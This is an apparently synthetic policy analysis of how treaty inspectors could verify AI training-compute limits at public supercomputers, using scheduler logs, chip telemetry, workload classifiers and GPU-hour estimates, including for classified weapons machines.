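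The difference between domain and general models still matters, but for far fewer projects, because any model below the ceiling is legal. A team that wants to go above it would have to show its data in advance and prove that its model is a domain model. In doubtful cases the authority should treat the model as general. ESM3 would need this review under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, but most domain models of its time would not.

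A developer might try to train an enormous domain model and then add general text. The rule can prevent this by counting all the earlier compute as soon as the developer adds language or code. That may be too strict, because training on proteins probably does little to help a model write essays. But a more generous rule would require estimates of how much each kind of data contributes to general ability, and developers and inspectors would rarely agree on them.

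The rule addresses the main objections to an exemption fairly well. A government could not continue a large general project by moving it to a national laboratory, and a rival would not have to trust anyone's stated purpose. Laboratories could publish their general models on the same terms as other developers. Dangerous biological models would still need their own restrictions.

Laboratories that want to build large language models for science would lose the most. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would stop Switzerland from training another Apertus, and even 10^25 would rule out the trillion-parameter model once expected from Argonne. Laboratories could still tune existing models if the treaty set a separate limit for tuning, as the 2025 draft does.

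Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on how much training compute makes a model dangerous. If a general model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP is too dangerous for a company to build, it is no safer when a university builds it and publishes the weights. The treaty should raise the ceiling for everyone if such a model is safe enough for a university to build. A special permission for scientific institutions to train general models makes little sense in either case.

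Allowing simulation and domain models makes sense, but a dishonest operator could declare a protein run and train a model on text instead. Someone would therefore have to check what the machine was actually doing.

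## What an inspector could check at a public supercomputer

A public computing centre keeps records of every project to share out scarce computing time, find faulty jobs and show its funders what they paid for. An inspector could use these records to confirm much of what a laboratory declares about a training run. The records are least useful for checking what data a model learned from, which an inspector would need to know to apply a rule that treats domain models and general models differently.

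### The records that already exist

Under LUMI's terms of use (2026), LUMI settles a project's purpose before it opens a user's account, and users may use the machine only for that purpose. LUMI may publish each user's name and organisation, a description of the project and the resources used. The project's leader must report on progress if asked, and the team must publish its results unless a contract, for example for commercial work, allows otherwise.

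Users then submit jobs to a scheduler, the program that decides what runs when. They have to state in advance how many GPUs, how much memory and how much time each job needs, as *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) explains. LUMI can produce a report of a project's total use between any two dates, with a column for energy. It also compares use with the plan, and under its *Resource cut-off policy* (2026), most large research projects that have used 40% or less of their allocated time after six months lose part of what remains.

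Oak Ridge publishes more about the machine as a whole. *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025) breaks down Frontier's node-hours by programme and its use by job size, and describes how the centre vets projects and users, including for export control. Project members can download usage reports and filter their jobs by node count on an OLCF website. OLCF (2025) also counts 6,300 peer-reviewed publications since 2012. A project that used a large allocation and published nothing would stand out, though some of the centre's 175 industrial projects of the past five years may have had commercial reasons not to publish.

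| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Project proposal | purpose, methods, people | whether the team kept to it |
| Allocation award | the most time the team may use | how much it used |
| Scheduler log | who ran a job, when, on how many nodes | what the job calculated |
| Software environment | programs and libraries, such as Megatron-LM | the training data |
| Storage | size and dates of saved files | their contents |
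| Power use | how hard the chips worked | the kind of work |
| Publications | results the team reported | work it did not report |

Inspectors would need new permission to look inside users' files. LUMI's terms let it access those files to keep the service secure and working, which does not obviously include checking training text to verify compliance with a treaty. LUMI can change its terms with two weeks' notice, but contracts with companies and laws on personal data would still apply.

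### How a training run differs from a simulation

An inspector could also check readings from the chips. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) covers 75,703 jobs that ran on Perlmutter's A100s in one month. Every ten seconds, the machine records which arithmetic units are busy, how much data moves between chips and how much energy the chips use. These readings don't include job numbers, so the team matched them to the scheduler's log by node and time.

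Number format is the clearest difference between simulation and language model training. In 44% of the jobs, only the 64-bit units did a significant amount of work, which is typical of simulation. Language models mostly use 16-bit numbers in the chip's matrix units. However, the counter for those units does not show the number format, and an A100's matrix units can also do 64-bit arithmetic, so a high reading may come from a simulation. In 18% of the jobs, both the matrix units and the ordinary 64-bit units were active.

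The pattern of communication between chips differs too. In many simulations, each chip handles a region of space and mainly exchanges data with the chips handling neighbouring regions. Language-model training also needs regular exchanges across the whole job to average the gradients. Some turbulence simulations send data between all their chips as well, so this pattern is evidence of training but doesn't prove it.

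A large training run also lasts much longer than most jobs. Perlmutter's jobs on several nodes typically took one to three hours, and none could run longer than 48 hours. A run like the one for Apertus would appear in the log as weeks of linked jobs of the same size. Long climate simulations also run as chains of jobs and save their state, but they usually save a growing series of results as well. A language model's full checkpoints stay the same size, about half a terabyte each for a model like Poro at 14 bytes per parameter.

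The number of chips a job uses is a poor guide to whether it is training a language model. Abraham and colleagues mention a NASA simulation of supersonic flow that used 33,880 GPUs, or 90% of Frontier's total. That is far more than any public team has used to train a finished language model.

### What the classification studies can tell apart

Researchers have tried for years to recognise programs from such readings. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) describes identifying the programs on a whole rack of servers with one power sensor. The best-known public test came from the MIT SuperCloud, a research cluster. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) labelled each of 3,430 deep-learning jobs with one of 26 network designs, then gave classifiers about a minute of seven readings from each GPU, including power, temperature and memory use.

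The best classifier identified the right design 93% of the time when given a minute of data from the middle of a job. The best result for the start of a job was 83%, perhaps because many programs begin by loading data similarly. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) summarised each job from beginning to end and reached at least 95%, compared with 90% for their best result from a single slice. An inspector would usually have the complete record, so summarising the whole job fits the task better.

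These figures probably overstate what an inspector could achieve. The labelled set contains no simulations, and its only language models are BERT and DistilBERT, which are tiny by current standards. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that the researchers mostly ran the labelled jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real users have. The 3,430 jobs also produced more than 17,000 GPU records, and neither paper mentions keeping each job's records together when splitting them into training and test sets. If records from one job ended up in both sets, the classifier was tested on a job it had also been trained on.

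Later studies have also included simulations. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, separated AI training from all other work, including scientific computing, with 98.2% accuracy in their baseline test, though mostly on rented GPUs rather than on a supercomputer. *Minos* (2026) groups programs by how they use power and hardware. It puts LSMS, a materials simulation, in the same power class as DeePMD, which uses machine learning to model atoms, but in a different performance class. This fits the argument in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that power data alone cannot separate AI training from climate or molecular simulation.

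None of these studies separates a general language model from a domain model with the same architecture. The MIT labels are based on network design, so a BERT trained on English and a BERT trained on protein sequences would count as the same class. Training either one involves multiplying matrices of nearly the same shape. The first and last layers differ because a protein model needs a vocabulary of only a few dozen tokens, while a language model needs tens of thousands. None of the studies tested whether this difference shows up in monitoring data.

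To tell a language model from a protein model, an inspector would have to see the training data and the model. One method is to rerun part of the training. The inspector loads a checkpoint, repeats the training on the declared data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Small differences are normal because parallel chips may round sums differently, but if the declared data were proteins and the model had learned from English, the rerun would not match. Koopmanschap and Barten find this method in three of the eight proposals they compare.

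Repeating a short part of a training run would take little compute. The 24 minutes between two of Apertus's checkpoints, for example, would take about 1,600 GPU-hours, or 0.03% of the main run. The difficulty is access, because the laboratory would have to hand over its code, data and weights, or let the inspector use them on the laboratory's machine.

### Comparing a declaration with the log

An inspector who sees only the log can still check whether a declared model accounts for the time used:

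expected GPU-hours ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens ÷ (3,600 × FLOP/s that each accelerator sustains)

Suppose a team says it trained a dense model like Poro on LUMI, with 34 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Each accelerator did about 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s of useful training in Poro's own run. The sum is:

6 × 3.4 × 10^10 × 10^12 ≈ 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP

2.0 × 10^23 ÷ (3,600 × 7 × 10^13) ≈ 810,000 GPU-hours

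LUMI's *Billing policy* counts whole chips, while the training software counts each half of a chip separately. If the log and the declaration differ by a factor of exactly two, this difference in units may fully explain it.

The logged figures in the next table are invented.

| Logged GPU-hours | Logged ÷ expected | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 0.4 | too little time for the declared training |
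| 810,000 | 1.0 | a match |
| 1,200,000 | 1.5 | plausible, if failures explain the excess |
| 2,500,000 | 3.1 | enough extra time for two more such models |

It is normal for a training run to take more GPU-hours than expected. BLOOM took about 1.6 times the GPU-hours implied by its fastest speed. The Apertus team expected a repeat of its run to take about 1.5 times as many hours with failures included as without them. If a final run takes more than about 1.5 times the expected hours, the project should therefore explain why, for example with a list of failed jobs. The inspector should count the project's trial runs and smaller models separately.

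It is harder to judge whether a team used too few hours without knowing how fast its program runs. In the first row, each chip would have had to sustain 49% of its peak speed, more than the 42% Hatanpää reached in his best published test on LUMI. The team may have trained on fewer tokens than it declared, started from someone else's model or done part of the work elsewhere. If the inspector first times the declared program on the same nodes for an hour, he or she can reasonably question a shortfall of even 10%.

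A ratio alone can hide a large amount of compute. An excess of half the expected hours amounts to about 10^23 FLOP for the Poro-like model and about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for Apertus, which is more than the whole training of ALIA-40B. The inspector should therefore also convert the unexplained hours into FLOP and compare the result with the treaty's limit. Small violations would still escape this check, because a run at the 2025 draft's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP takes only about 40,000 GPU-hours on LUMI at Poro's speed.

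Billed hours record how long a team reserved chips, including time the chips sat idle. On Perlmutter, 12% of jobs with four GPUs never used three of them. A GPU can also register as active while doing little arithmetic. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (2025) describes reports from users whose programs varied in speed while the usual measure of GPU activity stayed constant. An inspector can use the billing log for an upper estimate of the computation used in training, then narrow it with readings from the chips' arithmetic units.

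A centre could automate part of this inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal in which computing providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at data or code. LUMI already keeps such a running total for every project.

### Classified machines, partners and borrowed weights

America's nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, also has supercomputers. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, replaced Frontier at the top of the TOP500 list in November 2024, and its AMD chips can also train language models. A weapons laboratory's scheduler log could reveal which calculations matter to the laboratory, so the government would not show the log to foreign inspectors.

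At a minimum, the government would have to declare where the supercomputer is and how many chips of each type it has. Inspectors could then calculate the most training it could do and count all of that against the country's allowance. This would protect the other side from an undercount, but a large machine would exceed any limit discussed here within days. To show that the machine was doing less training than the maximum, the government would have to allow measurements on site. Nuclear warhead negotiators have studied instruments behind an "information barrier", which report only whether an object passes a test. A similar device could measure a supercomputer's number formats and network traffic and report only whether they looked like training. However, none of the studies on classifying workloads tested weapons simulations, and both sides would have to trust the device.

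If they could not agree on one, the only option left in the 2025 treaty draft is to switch the machine off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable as a last resort, but they assess only technical feasibility and leave out sovereignty. A nuclear power is unlikely to accept a shutdown of the machine that maintains its weapons. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own plan. The most realistic arrangement may be a declared number of chips with a fixed limit on replacements, though this would leave some doubt about how the chips are used.

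Training on a partner's computers is a simpler problem. If Arcee trains Genesis-Science-1 outside the national laboratories, the laboratories' logs will show at most the preparation of data and tests. The sponsor would have to declare every training site, and its contract with Arcee would have to give inspectors access to the computing provider's job records. Inspectors could then do the same calculation with the hours from all the sites.

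When a team builds on another developer's weights, the supercomputer's log may be accurate but cover little of the model's total compute. Poro 2's builders, for example, added roughly 1% to the compute used to train Llama. The team should name the exact model it started from and keep the first checkpoint. If the original weights are public, an inspector can compare them directly with that checkpoint. If they are private, the original developer would have to provide a copy or a digital fingerprint of the file, along with the original model's parameter and token counts.

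### Openness and the state

The main argument that public machines are easier to verify than company clusters is that they are usually run more openly. Outside reviewers read the proposals, users from many institutions share the nodes, and most teams want to publish. If a centre gave a third of the machine to an unexplained project, hundreds of scientists would notice the longer queues. Cankur, at the University of Maryland, was able to study a month of Perlmutter's work with colleagues from the centre that runs it. Companies also log their clusters' work for billing, but have few reasons to show the logs to anyone.

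Public data on supercomputer operations are still limited. At a 2025 meeting on the subject, researchers rated the quality of the public datasets at 1.6 out of 5, according to HPC ODA's *Operational Data Analytics*. Cankur and colleagues note that comparable data from other sites are hard to get because permissions and monitoring systems differ. German centres have had trouble classifying jobs even for their own purposes. *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024) calls machine learning on their monitoring data "feasible but challenging", and many of the centres still look for faulty jobs by hand.

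The objection that states will shield their machines is more serious, because the state being inspected also owns the records. Nobody can send inspectors into a government facility and fine the government for refusing, as a government can with a company. The government may also declare a project secret or reserve a machine for urgent national work.

For machines like LUMI and Frontier, the first claim is still the stronger one. A government could close such a machine to outsiders only by turning away its users, which other countries would see as a warning. A weapons laboratory has no outside users, so other countries would get no such warning there. A company's data centre would probably be easier to inspect than a weapons laboratory. A treaty should therefore base the level of inspection on what a machine's operator is willing to show, regardless of who owns the machine.

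With little extra work, open centres could make their records more useful for checking a treaty. HPC ODA's *SC25 ODA Birds of a Feather* (2025) reports that Jülich's monitoring tool, LLview, already gives people different access depending on their role. The centre could therefore add a role for inspectors. If inspectors also received a copy of the scheduler log each day, they would keep those copies even if a government later closed the machine.
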